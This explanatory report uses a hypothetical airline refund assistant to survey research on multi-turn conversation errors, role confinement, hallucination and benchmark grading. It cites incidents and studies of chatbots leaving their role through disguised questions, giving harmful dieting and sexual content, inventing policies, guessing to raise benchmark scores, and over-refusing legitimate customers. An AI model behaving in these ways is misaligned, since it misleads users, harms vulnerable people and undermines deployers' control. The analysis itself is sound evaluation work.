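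The models also underused material from the middle of the conversation. In summaries written after eight batches of documents, 20% of citations were to the newest batch and only 8% were to the second batch.

In *What If LLMs Ate Their Words*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) tested how a model's earlier replies affect its final answer. They took finished conversations, replaced every reply except the last with "Acknowledged" and had the model write its final answer again. On tasks with a right or wrong answer, this fixed 303 of 595 failures (51%) but caused 195 of 1,329 earlier successes (15%) to fail.

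Some of those answers would have changed anyway, since repeated runs can differ even at temperature zero. To check for this, Li and colleagues reran 40 selected conversations on Qwen3-14B, a small open-weight model. Conversations with blanked replies scored 36 points higher than those with the original replies. But across all the models and tasks, the average gain from blanking was only 2.7 points. Programming scores fell without the earlier replies, presumably because those replies contained useful work as well as mistakes.

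The same problem occurs in real conversations. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (Huang, Choshen and colleagues, 2026) calls it "context pollution". In one example, a user asked for code that used a data-analysis method called UMAP and later asked for a different method, t-SNE. The model carried over a setting from the UMAP code and introduced a bug. Without its earlier reply in the context, it wrote correct code.

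### A refund conversation that goes wrong

Suppose a customer asks the airline's assistant what she would get back if she cancelled her flight to Lisbon. The assistant looks up the booking, which she paid €210 for nine days ago, and offers a voucher for €170. In her second message she asks for cash instead, and the assistant explains that the policy allows only a voucher after 24 hours. In her third she asks whether waiting until tomorrow would change the amount, and the assistant says no. In her fourth she writes, "OK. It's just that I've had an operation and my doctor says I can't fly."

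Under the airline's policy, human staff handle anything involving illness, so the assistant should now stop and transfer her to them. But the context contains three replies written as if this were an ordinary cancellation, so the assistant might instead wish her a quick recovery, repeat the €170 offer and ask her to confirm. If she had mentioned the operation in her first message, there would have been no earlier offer to repeat.

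The first reply was correct given the information the assistant had. *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) similarly defends the models, arguing that training rewards giving helpful answers over asking repeated questions, so a model reasonably fills gaps with what a typical user would want. The simulated users in this test rarely correct a wrong assumption, and the model treats their silence as agreement. The paper concludes that larger models and better training cannot close the gap alone, because the conversation lacks the necessary information.

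This explains the early guesses better than the final errors. By the last message, the conversation contains every fact, and the same models usually succeed when given those facts in a single list. Training also seems to help. *Found in Conversation* (Chen, Wu and Leskovec, 2026) used small models given the complete request to train copies given it in pieces. The copies reached 92–100% of the score they could get from a single message.

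### Whether newer models have closed the gap

When Laban's team repeated the test on models from GPT-5 onward, the drop in accuracy shrank from 39% to 33%, according to The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy*. Some models lost only 10–20% on Python tasks. But Liu and colleagues found that GPT-5.2 still dropped from over 90% to 48.5% across four of the tasks.

Losses were smaller in the September 2026 study by Li and colleagues: 13.7 points for GPT-5.6 Luna, 16.4 for Grok 4.5 and 19.3 for GPT-4o. Much of the difference from the original study comes from the set-up, since GPT-4o was tested in both and had lost about 28 points on the same six types of task in the original. Comparing models within the new study is fairer, and there Luna lost about 30% less than GPT-4o. Grok had the best scores on complete requests but not the smallest loss, so an airline couldn't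 choose a model for this job from single-message benchmarks.

Other kinds of conversation show a similar gap. *TurnWise* (2026), a test of general chat, found that GPT-5 Chat did worse over several turns than in its own single-turn answers. *SCB* (2026), a benchmark for voice assistants, found that four commercial systems lost between 5 and 25 points when details came over several turns instead of in one combined message. But one of them, GPT-4o Realtime, scored higher with the split request (76.6%) than with the original complete wording (70.0%), so the choice of baseline can change the result from a loss to a gain.

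Researchers also disagree about how well these simulations represent real use. Laban and colleagues think they underestimate the problem, since real users change their minds and leave out facts altogether. Huang and colleagues argue that the set-up is too narrow. They found that 36.4% of follow-up messages in real conversations made sense on their own. A refund desk will get some messages that make sense on their own and some that depend on earlier ones, and the airline could estimate the share of each from its own logs.

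### Restating the facts and starting afresh

The easiest remedy is to add a line to the system prompt. When Laban and colleagues told GPT-4o that the user might not give all the information at once and that it could ask for clarification, its average score rose from 59.1 to 60.2. A more specific instruction, such as to ask about illness before quoting an amount, might work better, but they did not test one.

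They also tried repeating the facts, with these average scores on four tasks:

| How the model got the details | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Original request, one message | 93.0 | 86.8 |
| All the pieces listed in one message | 90.9 | 84.4 |
| One piece per message | 59.1 | 50.4 |
| Each message repeats all earlier pieces | 65.3 | 61.8 |
| One piece per message, then a full restatement | 76.6 | 66.5 |

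Repeating the facts in every message recovered 18% of GPT-4o's loss and 31% of GPT-4o-mini's. The final restatement recovered about half of GPT-4o's loss. But it also included a statement that the model's earlier answers were wrong, and an airline would not know whether those answers were wrong or which message would be the customer's last.

Both methods leave the earlier guesses in the context, whereas a new conversation removes them. Laban and colleagues therefore advise users to ask the model to gather everything they have told it, then paste the result into a new chat. The score of 90.9 for a single list shows how well this could work if the list is complete and correct. They did not test lists that a model had compiled from a conversation already going wrong.

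Liu and colleagues tested something close to that. One model rewrote the conversation as a single complete request, and a second model answered the request without seeing the original exchange. This raised GPT-4o-mini's score from 53.6% to 73.9% and GPT-5.2's from 48.5% to 72.6%. An ordinary summary raised GPT-4o-mini's score to only 54.7%, and a memory tool that stores facts about the user raised it to 56.5%. The rewriting model had used a few examples from the same benchmark to learn rules such as using only facts the user had stated and ignoring the assistant's guesses, so it might do less well with real customers, whose requests vary more.

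The airline could run this kind of rewriting in the background, without making the customer repeat herself. It should not delete the assistant's side of the conversation, because a customer who writes "yes, the second option" is referring to something the assistant said. Huang and colleagues found that replacing each earlier reply with a one-sentence summary often gave answers as good as those from the full transcript. But a rewrite or summary can lose a fact. If it left out the operation, the second model would receive what looked like a routine request for a €170 voucher.

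## Why an assistant given one job answers questions outside it

The airline's assistant can fail even when it has every fact it needs, because it may answer questions the airline never meant it to answer. It could give medical advice to the customer with chest pain because it runs on a general-purpose model whose training data included a lot of medical text.

### Why a system prompt is a weak limit

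A provider trains one model for thousands of deployers, who use it for legal research, homework help and much else. An airline can use a system prompt to tell the model to handle only refunds, but the prompt doesn't change the model's parameters, so the model keeps all its other abilities. A refusal is also generated text, so the assistant declines a medical question only if the prompt has made "I can only help with refunds" a more likely reply than an answer.

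In the IBM study *Reducing the Scope of Language Models*, Yunis, Huo and colleagues (2024) wrote that models trained to refuse dangerous requests "will still happily answer any question, irrelevant or not". They tried to confine small open-weight models to narrow jobs, such as judging whether a film review was positive. In one comparison, a system prompt alone produced refusals for only 42% of off-topic requests of unfamiliar kinds in one group of tasks and 28% in another.

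Extra training worked better. A method called Circuit Breakers, which disrupts the model's internal processing of off-topic requests, raised those figures to 79% and 96%. Ordinary fine-tuning, in which the model trains on off-topic requests paired with the reply "I cannot answer that", did best when the examples were varied enough. Today's models are far stronger than the ones in this study, but an airline that rents its model may still be able to change little besides the system prompt.

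### How helpfulness pulls against a narrow role

Providers also train their models to be helpful, and a narrow role requires a model to withhold help it could give. Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* (2026), which sets out how the company wants its Claude models to behave, lets deployers restrict Claude to their core use. But if the system prompt neither covers nor excludes a request, Claude should generally default to helping. For example, if Claude is deployed as a customer-service assistant for a software product, it can typically answer a general coding question, since the business would probably want that. Anthropic also warns that being unhelpful is never "trivially" safe.

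OpenAI's equivalent document, the *Model Spec* (2025), gives a contrasting example. A developer's prompt describes an agent for a recipe app, and a user asks for the latest sports news. The prompt doesn't mention sport, but the model should decline and offer cooking help, because the request goes against the spirit of the developer's instructions.

The two examples conflict less than they seem to, because both providers want the model to work out what the deployer would have wanted, and coding is much closer to a software company's business than sport is to recipes. But this leaves the boundary to the model's judgement. Suppose a customer asks the refund assistant whether travel insurance would cover a missed connection. An airline that sells insurance might want it to answer, while another airline's lawyers might object. If the prompt doesn't mention insurance, the model has to guess, and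 it may guess differently from one run to the next.

A flat refusal can also be wrong. Regardless of the deployer's instructions, Anthropic wants Claude to tell users what it can't help with, so they can look elsewhere, and to refer them to emergency services when a life may be at risk. By that standard, the refund assistant should tell the customer with chest pain to get urgent medical help and say it can't advise further.

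### Testing whether a model keeps to its role

Most safety tests check whether a model will help someone cause harm, for example by giving instructions for a weapon. In *OffTopicEval*, Lei, Gumma and colleagues (2025) argue that businesses also need what they call operational safety, a model's ability to accept requests within its role and refuse those outside it. A refund assistant fails at operational safety if it solves a chemistry exam question, even though this harms nobody, or if it refuses to discuss refunds.

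They turned each model into 21 different assistants, including one for a bank, one for medical appointments and one for human resources. The system prompts were detailed. Each described the role, listed what to handle and what to refuse, supplied a stock reply for off-topic requests and gave examples. The researchers then tested 20 open-weight models with three kinds of question, in English, Chinese and Hindi:

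- For each role, 50 legitimate questions, which ChatGPT wrote and three people checked.
- 3,351 plain off-topic questions, taken from exams in subjects such as astronomy and accounting.
- The same exam questions, reworded by another model to look relevant to the role while still asking for the same thing.

The score combines A, the percentage of legitimate questions the model accepts, with R, the average of its refusal rates on the plain and reworded off-topic questions:

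score = 2 × A × R / (A + R)

The score is the harmonic mean of the acceptance rate and R, which stays closer to the lower of the two numbers than an ordinary average does. Meta's Llama-3.3 70B accepted 99.62% of legitimate questions in English. It refused 69.73% of the plain off-topic questions but only 4.21% of the reworded ones, so R is 36.97. Its score is 2 × 99.62 × 36.97 / (99.62 + 36.97), or 53.9, whereas an ordinary average would be 68.3. A model that answers everything or refuses everything scores zero.

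### How often models leave their role

The paper's introduction gives average miss rates of 12% for plain off-topic questions and 71% for reworded ones, based on three of the larger models (Llama-3.3 70B, Qwen-3 235B and Gemma-3 27B). The 12% matches the paper's detailed results, but the 71% is really the percentage-point drop in the models' refusal rate, which fell from 88% on plain questions to 17% on reworded ones. Their miss rate on reworded questions was therefore 83%. Across 12 models, two from each of six families, the average miss rates in English were 30% for plain questions and 74% for reworded ones.

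Qwen-3 235B refused 99% of the plain questions, while Llama-3.1 8B refused 25%. Mistral 24B had the best score of the 12 models, at 80.0, largely because it refused 76% of the reworded questions. But it also refused 27% of legitimate questions.

Lei and colleagues also tested six closed models in English, and the strongest did much better:

| Model | Accepts legitimate questions | Refuses plain off-topic | Refuses reworded off-topic | Score |
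|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 99.8% | 95.1% | 95.2% | 97.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94.8% | 99.9% | 99.2% | 97.1 |
| GPT-5 | 99.1% | 98.4% | 63.4% | 89.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 96.7% | 98.9% | 37.3% | 79.9 |
| GPT-4o mini | 64.8% | 97.6% | 92.7% | 77.1 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 99.9% | 7.9% | 78.0% | 60.1 |

Strangely, Claude 3.5 Haiku answered 92% of the plain exam questions but only 22% of the disguised ones. The high scores at the top of the table also have limits, because the researchers used a further attack to get flagship models to answer a coding question outside their role. They call a good score necessary but not sufficient.

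Letting a model reason before it answers had mixed effects. Of seven Qwen-3 models tested both ways, five scored lower in English when they reasoned. Lei and colleagues suggest that reasoning gives a model more opportunity to justify answering. But this can't be a general rule, because Qwen-3 30B rose from 65 to 89 with reasoning and the 4B model from 51 to 79.

The exam questions only roughly represent what real customers ask, since customers rarely ask an airline about abstract algebra or disguise a question on purpose. Most of their off-topic questions probably fall just outside the assistant's role, like the ones about chest pain and insurance. The rewording may also have changed what some of the questions asked. A model used as a checker found that nearly 99% still asked for the same thing, but five models' accuracy was 12 to 14 points lower on the questions reworded for the bank assistant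 than on the originals.

Published results for 2026 models focus less on off-topic questions. In *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, Guo and Wolfe (2026) scored OpenAI's models on 596 short conversations covering all the text-only parts of the Model Spec. GPT-4o complied in 72% of them, GPT-5.3 Instant in 84% and GPT-5.4 Thinking in 87%. Keeping to a role is only one of many things the test covers, along with honesty and style, and it uses simple, everyday prompts, so we can't tell from these figures how often the models would answer a disguised question.

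*ScopeBench* (2026) is closer to the subject, but it tests agents' actions rather than their answers. The eight models stayed within their stated limits in 34% to 87% of runs, and the most capable models were spread widely across that range. A deployer therefore can't assume that switching to a more capable model will keep its assistant in its role.

### Longer prompts and reminders

A more thorough system prompt can make an assistant refuse more off-topic questions, but it can also make it refuse more legitimate ones. Lei and colleagues tested this by splitting their prompts into eight paragraphs and adding them one at a time. Llama-3.3 70B refused 18% of plain off-topic questions with the first paragraph alone, 85% with six paragraphs, and 71% with all eight. It never refused more than 5% of the reworded questions. Mistral 24B's refusals of reworded questions rose from 7% to 77%, but its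 acceptance of legitimate questions fell from 91% to 72%.

The researchers suspected that an off-topic question weakens the system prompt's influence because it comes right before the reply. So they added a reminder after the user's message, which a deployer's software could do without showing the user. In one version, they told the model to go back to its system prompt and then respond. In the other, they told it to reduce the question to its simplest form and respond to that, which removes some of the question's disguise.

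| Model | Reminder | Accepts legitimate questions | Refuses plain off-topic | Refuses reworded off-topic | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3 70B | None | 99.6% | 69.7% | 4.2% | 53.9 |
| | Of the question | 91.4% | 96.5% | 37.1% | 77.3 |
| | Of the role | 98.3% | 98.4% | 85.4% | 95.0 |
| GPT-5 | None | 99.1% | 98.4% | 63.4% | 89.0 |
| | Of the question | 98.4% | 98.9% | 74.5% | 92.2 |
| | Of the role | 98.2% | 99.3% | 73.4% | 91.9 |
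| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | None | 96.7% | 98.9% | 37.3% | 79.9 |
| | Of the question | 81.9% | 100% | 70.6% | 83.6 |
| | Of the role | 56.6% | 100% | 93.8% | 71.4 |

Adding one sentence about the role greatly improved Llama's results with almost no downside, but the same sentence would make Flash-Lite disastrous at a refund desk. Suppose 1,000 of the airline's 100,000 monthly conversations are off-topic. At these rates, adding the sentence would raise the number of legitimate customers turned away from about 3,300 to about 43,000. It would prevent about 11 off-topic answers if the 1,000 questions were all plain, or about 565 if they were all disguised. The score doesn't reflect this harm because it weights acceptance and refusal equally, while nearly everyone who contacts a refund desk wants to talk about a refund.

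A reminder that works in one language can fail in another. Reminding Mistral of its role raised its acceptance of legitimate questions from 73% to 80% in English, but cut it from 75% to 30% in Chinese and from 67% to 19% in Hindi. Spanish wasn't tested, so the airline would have to check it separately.

In the human-resources role, Llama-3.3 normally refused 99.6% of plain off-topic questions, but it refused only 53% of them after it had answered a single reworded one. Phi-4 and Qwen-3 30B also got worse, while Gemma and Mistral barely changed on plain questions. The first off-topic answer probably makes another more likely, as with early guesses in long conversations. A deployer that tests only opening messages would miss this effect.

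Strict limits can make an assistant refuse a legitimate question because it contains a suspicious word. *Carolina Guide* (2026), which describes an assistant for university policies, calls this a dead-end refusal. Its remedy is to search for permitted content related to the question and offer the user clickable rephrasings that the assistant can answer. An airline's refund assistant that refused a request because it included "my doctor says I can't fly" would turn away a customer the airline had specifically planned for.

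### Whether a harmless off-topic answer matters

A sceptic could reasonably call most of this an annoyance that costs companies little. In March 2026, people noticed that Pepper, the ordering chatbot of the restaurant chain Chipotle, would write computer code. Gizmodo's *Should You Hijack a Corporate AI Chatbot for Free Tokens?* describes how one developer then connected it to a programming tool, a route that Chipotle quickly blocked. A lawyer interviewed by Gizmodo compared the episode to taking too many free cheese samples at Costco, and a law professor said that it didn't meaningfully affect Chipotle's costs. They were discussing legal liability, but the point about cost applies more widely.

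Lei and colleagues take harmless answers much more seriously. In their view, an assistant that answers a forbidden but harmless question has "fundamentally lost control", and a model that can't recognise an obvious off-topic question can't be trusted with a complicated policy. They cite the Air Canada case as an example of the possible consequences.

That example doesn't fit the argument well, because Air Canada's chatbot was doing its job when it answered a question about fares. Its error was an invented answer within its role. The paper also doesn't test whether models that answer trivia are worse at following complicated policies. Claude 3.5 Haiku's results suggest that the link may be weak, since its failure on plain questions didn't carry over to disguised ones. The strongest support for the "lost control" view is the experiment in which one slip led to more, but two of the five models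 in it kept refusing plain questions.

The risk of an off-topic answer probably depends more on its subject than on its being off-topic. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) gives the example of an assistant on a clinical research platform that should answer only questions about configuring the software. If it recommends a treatment, it may breach regulations or professional rules even if the recommendation is correct. Answering an exam question about astronomy carries no such risk.

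Ordinary company chatbots do answer questions on riskier subjects. Reporters for The Information, a technology news site, asked the chatbot of Glean, an AI search company, how much vodka to buy for a party of about 20 people. It suggested two or three bottles, and also responded to requests for medical and legal advice in case a guest got hurt. A chatbot from AutoRabit, which sells tools for software developers, advised first-time users of magic mushrooms to take a smaller dose.

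An assistant can also embarrass a company with a reply the company would not have approved, even when nobody is in danger. In January 2024, the delivery company DPD's chatbot wrote a poem about its own uselessness and called DPD "the worst delivery firm in the world", as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2024) reported in *AI chatbot calls itself ‘useless,’ writes elaborate poem about its shortcomings*.

The airline could log its assistant's off-topic answers by subject and focus on those about medicine, law and money, since helping a customer with a crossword costs it only the price of a few hundred tokens.

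### Tessa, a chatbot for people with eating disorders

Researchers built the chatbot Tessa with funding from the US National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA) to help prevent eating disorders. At first it couldn't leave that role, because it could give only replies that people had written in advance. Ellen Fitzsimmons-Craft, a psychologist who helped lead the team, said they chose this design because AI wasn't ready for these users. In 2022 Cass, the company that operated Tessa, added a question-and-answer feature that used generative AI to write new replies, according to Michigan Public's *An eating disorders chatbot offered dieting advice* (2023).

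In May 2023, NEDA was closing a human helpline that nearly 70,000 people had used the year before, according to WHYY's *National Eating Disorders Association phases out human helpline, pivots to chatbot*. Sharon Maxwell, a consultant who had struggled with an eating disorder since childhood, tried NEDA's chatbot, Tessa, and asked how it supported people like her. It suggested losing one to two pounds a week, eating no more than 2,000 calories a day and keeping a daily deficit of 500 to 1,000 calories. Maxwell sent screenshots to NEDA, which took Tessa offline less than 24 hours later.

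Maxwell noted that this advice might sound benign to most people. A general safety test would probably pass it, since doctors and diet companies give similar advice every day. The advice was dangerous because of who was asking, and NEDA said it broke its policy.

NEDA and Cass disagree about how this happened. NEDA's chief executive said that Cass had never told NEDA about the change and that NEDA would not have approved it. Cass's founder said the upgrade was part of NEDA's contract. If NEDA's account is right, it was promoting what it thought was a fixed set of expert-written replies after the product had changed.

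Scripted replies may have failed too. In October 2022, the head of another eating-disorder charity complained that Tessa had told her to replace "unhealthy" snacks with healthy ones. Cass's founder said the line came from the script, but Fitzsimmons-Craft denied that her team had written it. The line disappeared soon after the complaint. An operator can delete a scripted sentence, but a generated answer has no stored sentence to delete, and the next user may get the same advice in different words.

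### Kumma, a talking teddy bear

Kumma, a $99 teddy bear from the Singapore company FoloToy, ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o. On 13 November 2025, the US consumer group PIRG published a report on AI toys that singled out the bear. Fox Business' *Watchdog group warns AI teddy bear discusses sexually explicit content, dangerous activities* reported that it had discussed sexual practices and explained how to find knives. Engadget's *Sales of a teddy bear were suspended* added that FoloToy's products would tell a child where to find matches.

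PIRG's researchers raised the first sexual topic themselves, so their test doesn't show how often a child would hear such things. But the bear went beyond what they had asked for, becoming more graphic and "introducing new sexual concepts of its own", according to a passage of their report carried by LexisNexis.

Telling an adult where people usually keep matches is ordinary household help. GPT-4o had no information that its words would come out of a teddy bear unless FoloToy supplied it, and even a clear instruction would have been one more piece of text in the context. FoloToy suspended sales and began a safety review. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Steps In After FoloToy's AI Teddy Bear Talks Inappropriate Sexual Topics* reported that OpenAI told PIRG it had suspended the developer for violating its policies. The suspension cut the toymaker off from GPT-4o.

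## Why missing information gets filled with invented answers

The volcano question is within the refund assistant's role, but the airline's policy doesn't cover it. The invented sixty-day window is a hallucination, a plausible but false statement.

A customer of Cursor, a company that makes an AI programming tool, received a similar answer in April 2025. The software had started logging people out when they switched devices. When the customer asked support about it, "Sam" replied by email that the logouts were expected under a new login policy. Fortune reported that Sam was an AI system and that the policy didn't exist. eWeek quoted the email as describing "one device per subscription as a core security feature". Programmers often work on several machines, and the story led to a wave of cancellations.

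Many software companies do limit accounts to one device, so the email was a likely continuation of the customer's question. The true answer, that support didn't know the cause yet, was probably a less likely continuation because companies rarely publish replies like that.

### Why accurate training text still leads to false statements

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) sets out the best-known explanation for invented answers. Three of its four authors work at OpenAI. The researchers asked DeepSeek-V3, an open-weight model, for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of which were wrong because Kalai's birthday is in autumn.

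The first half of their argument concerns pretraining, in which a model learns to imitate a huge collection of text and becomes what they call a base model. They prove that a base model will usually produce errors even if the text contains none.

The proof connects writing statements with sorting them into true and false. It uses a set of statements, half of them true ones from the training text and half false ones picked at random. A base model gives every statement a probability, so an observer can sort the set by labeling a statement true if its probability is above a threshold (one divided by the number of possible false statements) and false otherwise.

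Sorting can go wrong in two ways. If a false statement lands above the threshold, the model has a real chance of writing it. If a true statement lands below, the model gives the truth too little probability. Its probabilities must add up to 1, so the missing share goes mostly to false statements. Both mistakes therefore imply false output:

error rate ≥ 2 × (sorting error rate) − V/E − δ

V is the number of valid statements and E is the number of false ones. The 2 is there because true and false statements each make up only half of the pile. δ is the gap between the probability the model gives to everything above the threshold and the share of the training text that falls there. Kalai and colleagues argue that δ is small after pretraining, because a model with a large gap could improve its predictions just by scaling those probabilities up or down.

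For one person's birthday, there are 364 false dates and two valid replies, the true date and "I don't know". The ratio of valid replies to false ones, V/E, is therefore 2/364, or about 0.5%. If the sorting error rate is 10%, the model will produce a false birthday at a rate of at least 19.5% minus δ.

Spelling follows patterns that a model can learn, so base models rarely misspell words. Birthdays have no pattern, so a model has to learn each one separately. For facts like these, the paper links the error rate to the share of facts that appear exactly once in the training text. If 20% of birthdays appear exactly once, a base model should get at least about 20% wrong. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) proved an earlier version of this result that didn't cover questions or "I don't know" replies.

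The link comes from a method Alan Turing devised to estimate how much a sample has missed. If a birdwatcher records 100 sightings and 20 are of species seen only once, the chance that the next bird is a new species is about 20%. Similarly, if many birthdays appear only once in the training text, many others probably don't appear at all.

An airline's fee may appear on only one web page, while hundreds of other pages give other airlines' fees. The airline may have no rule for volcanic eruptions, but the model has still learned what such rules look like, including that they often set a number of days.

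Some false answers have causes other than missing information. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 ten times how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", and it answered 2 or 3 each time. The question contained all the necessary information, but the model receives the word as four tokens rather than eight letters. DeepSeek-R1 spelled out the word in its reasoning and correctly counted one D.

### How grading rewards a guess

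Developers train base models further, often to reduce hallucinations. Kalai and colleagues argue that many survive because most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and zero for anything else, so guessing can raise a model's score but never lower it. They checked ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, gave partial credit, but under its scoring guide "I don't know" could still score lower than an answer rated fair despite containing false statements.

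Suppose two models each know the answers to 60 of 100 questions. Model A declines to answer the other 40, while Model B guesses and gets 10 of them right. An ordinary benchmark gives A 60 points and B 70, so a developer that wants to rank first on the leaderboard has a reason to prefer B.

Their remedy is to state a confidence threshold, t, in the instructions for each question. A right answer earns one point, "I don't know" earns zero, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points. With a threshold of 75%, a wrong answer costs 0.75/0.25, or three points. (The paper prints a penalty of 2 for this threshold, but its own formula gives 3.) If p is the chance that an answer is right, its expected score is:

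p − 3 × (1 − p) = 4p − 3

This is positive only when p is above 75%.

| Chance of being right | Expected score, ordinary grading | Expected score, three-point penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| 75% | 0.75 | 0 |
| 50% | 0.50 | −1.00 |
| 5% | 0.05 | −2.80 |

"I don't know" scores zero in both columns, so ordinary grading favours answering even with a 5% chance of being right. With the penalty, model A still gets 60 points, but model B gets 70 minus 90, or −20.

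Kalai and colleagues would ideally base the penalty for a wrong answer on the harm it does, but they think this is impractical for general benchmarks because the harm depends on the use. An airline can set the penalty more easily because it has only one use to consider. If it thinks that promising a nonexistent refund does nine times as much harm as a correct answer does good, its confidence threshold for answering is 90%.

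They also want established benchmarks to adopt this rule, because they think a few specialised hallucination tests won't change much if every prominent leaderboard still rewards guessing.

### Weak points in the argument

The theorem covers base models, but companies deploy models that have had a lot of further training. Kalai and colleagues say that hallucinations are inevitable only for base models. They point out that a program could use a calculator and a database of questions and answers, say "I don't know" to anything those can't answer, and never hallucinate. So the airline can't use the theorem to predict how often its assistant will invent a rule.

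So the explanation for what happens in deployed products rests on the grading argument, which has weaker evidence. The paper shows that guessing is the best strategy under ordinary grading and that ordinary grading is common, but it doesn't compare models trained under different scoring rules. Other pressures could produce the same behaviour. Users' ratings helped make GPT-4o more sycophantic in April 2025, and they might also favour a confident answer over an honest "I don't know".

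The proposed rule also works only if a model's confidence matches its accuracy. The paper reprints OpenAI's charts showing that GPT-4 was well calibrated before reinforcement learning (training by reward) but less so afterwards. A model that is wrongly 95% confident in its volcano rule would still state it under a 90% threshold. The three birthdays DeepSeek-V3 gave also show that telling a model to answer only if it knows may do little without suitable training.

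Sorting every reply into right, wrong and "I don't know" is crude, as the paper acknowledges. An assistant that misstates the €40 fee as €45 and one that invents a whole policy both count as wrong. The three categories also leave out replies that hedge, omit a doubtful detail or ask a question, even though a question is often the best reply to an unclear message at a refund desk.

The argument would also be more convincing if it explained why developers facing the same leaderboards produce models that guess at such different rates.

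### How often leading models guess

The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures this with AA-Omniscience, a set of factual questions in fields including law, health and business. Jackson, Keating and colleagues introduced it in *AA-Omniscience* in November 2025. The current version has 3,000 questions in the firm's main index, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*.

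In November 2026, *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...* (2026) reported a "hallucination rate" of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort. *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1...* (2026), published by the same firm in October, gave rates of 50% for Claude Opus 5.5 at maximum effort, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon at high effort and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

These figures don't mean that 59% of Astra's answers were false. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the test's results page, gives the formula:

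hallucination rate = wrong answers / (wrong + partly right + not attempted)

The denominator leaves out every question the model got right. Suppose two models each give 12 wrong answers on a 100-question test. One gets 80 right and declines 8, so its rate is 12/20, or 60%. The other gets 40 right and declines 48, so its rate is 12/60, or 20%.

Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest accuracy on the test, at 79%. Its net score, the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, is 67, so it got about 12% of all questions wrong. That is about 57% of the 21% it didn't answer correctly, and this share is its hallucination rate. In November 2025, Grok 4 had a slightly higher rate, 64%, but it answered only 39% of questions correctly and got about 39% wrong, more than three times Fable's share. GPT-5 had the same accuracy as Grok 4 and a rate of 81%, so it got about half of all questions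 wrong. The firm has since removed questions that had become too easy, which makes the newer results more impressive if anything.

A low rate can also come from a weak model that rarely answers. LFM3-1.7B, which seems from its name to be tiny, has one of the lowest rates on the test, at 8%. Gemini 4 Carbon's rate rises from 4% at the medium effort setting to 11% at the high one, so an airline that turns up the effort to get better reasoning could also get more guesses.

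The net score subtracts one point for each wrong answer, which is Kalai and colleagues' rule with a threshold of 50%. With a three-point penalty, Fable's score would fall from 67 to about 43. A hypothetical model with 60% accuracy and a 4% hallucination rate would score 58 with the one-point penalty and 55 with the three-point one, so the larger penalty would put it ahead of Fable. A deployer should therefore decide how heavily to penalize wrong answers before choosing a model from a leaderboard.

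The firm's main index partly adopts the reform that Kalai and colleagues wanted. AA-Omniscience makes up 15% of the index, with 10 points for accuracy and 5 for a low hallucination rate. Model A, the cautious one from the earlier example, would score 6 points for accuracy and all 5 for never guessing, or 11 in total. Model B would score 7 for accuracy and none for its hallucination rate, because it guessed wrong on every question it didn't get right.

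The wide spread in rates suggests that developers have considerable control over how much their models guess. This fits the claim that training after the base model matters, but it also means that common leaderboards don't force every developer to the same result. These rates don't predict how often a model would invent answers at the refund desk, because AA-Omniscience tests what a model remembers, whereas the airline can give the model its policy in writing.

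### Giving the model the documents

A long policy may not fit neatly into a system prompt, so many deployers use retrieval. The software divides the deployer's documents into passages, finds the few that best match the customer's message and adds them to the context before the model replies. The model can then copy the €40 fee from the page instead of relying on its training. Web search in a public chatbot works similarly. *Inside AI's election news diet* (Miyazaki and Thompson, 2026) explains that a model's training stops well before polling day, so it has to search for anything current about an election.

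Kalai and colleagues cite several studies in which retrieval reduced hallucinations, but they point out that ordinary grading still rewards guessing when the search finds nothing useful. The volcano question would cause this problem because no passage covers eruptions. The software might supply the closest match, perhaps a page on storm delays, and the model might apply the storm rule to the volcano.

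The search can also find last year's fee schedule, or the model can misread the right one. If the policy deducts €40 per passenger, the assistant might deduct it only once for a family of four and promise them €120 too much. In 2025 the European Broadcasting Union found that AI assistants misrepresented news content in 45% of the cases it evaluated, according to Voronoi, a data-graphics site.

The 2026 US midterm elections provided larger tests of chatbots that use web sources. Questions about voting rules, like those about a refund policy, have definite answers that change over time. The nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good commissioned a study of seven AI services, including ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot and Gemini. The researchers used common questions taken word for word from Google's search suggestions. They collected 151,872 answers with nearly 1.6 million citations, or about ten per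 answer.

Gardner (2026) reported in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* that 13.9% of answers about voting logistics in an October sample stated a wrong or outdated fact. In the same sample, 5.9% of answers could mislead a voter, for example into missing a deadline or going on the wrong day. Claude gave a wrong or outdated answer to about a third of the voting questions, Copilot to a quarter and ChatGPT to a tenth.

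NPR covered the test in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers* (2026) and reported the companies' replies. Anthropic said some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used its developer interface, but the nonprofit said it got comparable results on the web version. Microsoft said it had improved Copilot's election answers. Even if Anthropic's explanation is right, it should worry the airline, because its assistant would also use the developer interface.

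The services refused, returned an error or gave no answer to 32% of voting questions in Spanish, compared with 14% of the same questions in English. Only 15% of the Spanish answers' citations to official sources led to a page in Spanish. The airline's assistant could have the same trouble if the airline's policy exists only in English, so the airline should translate it and test retrieval in both languages.

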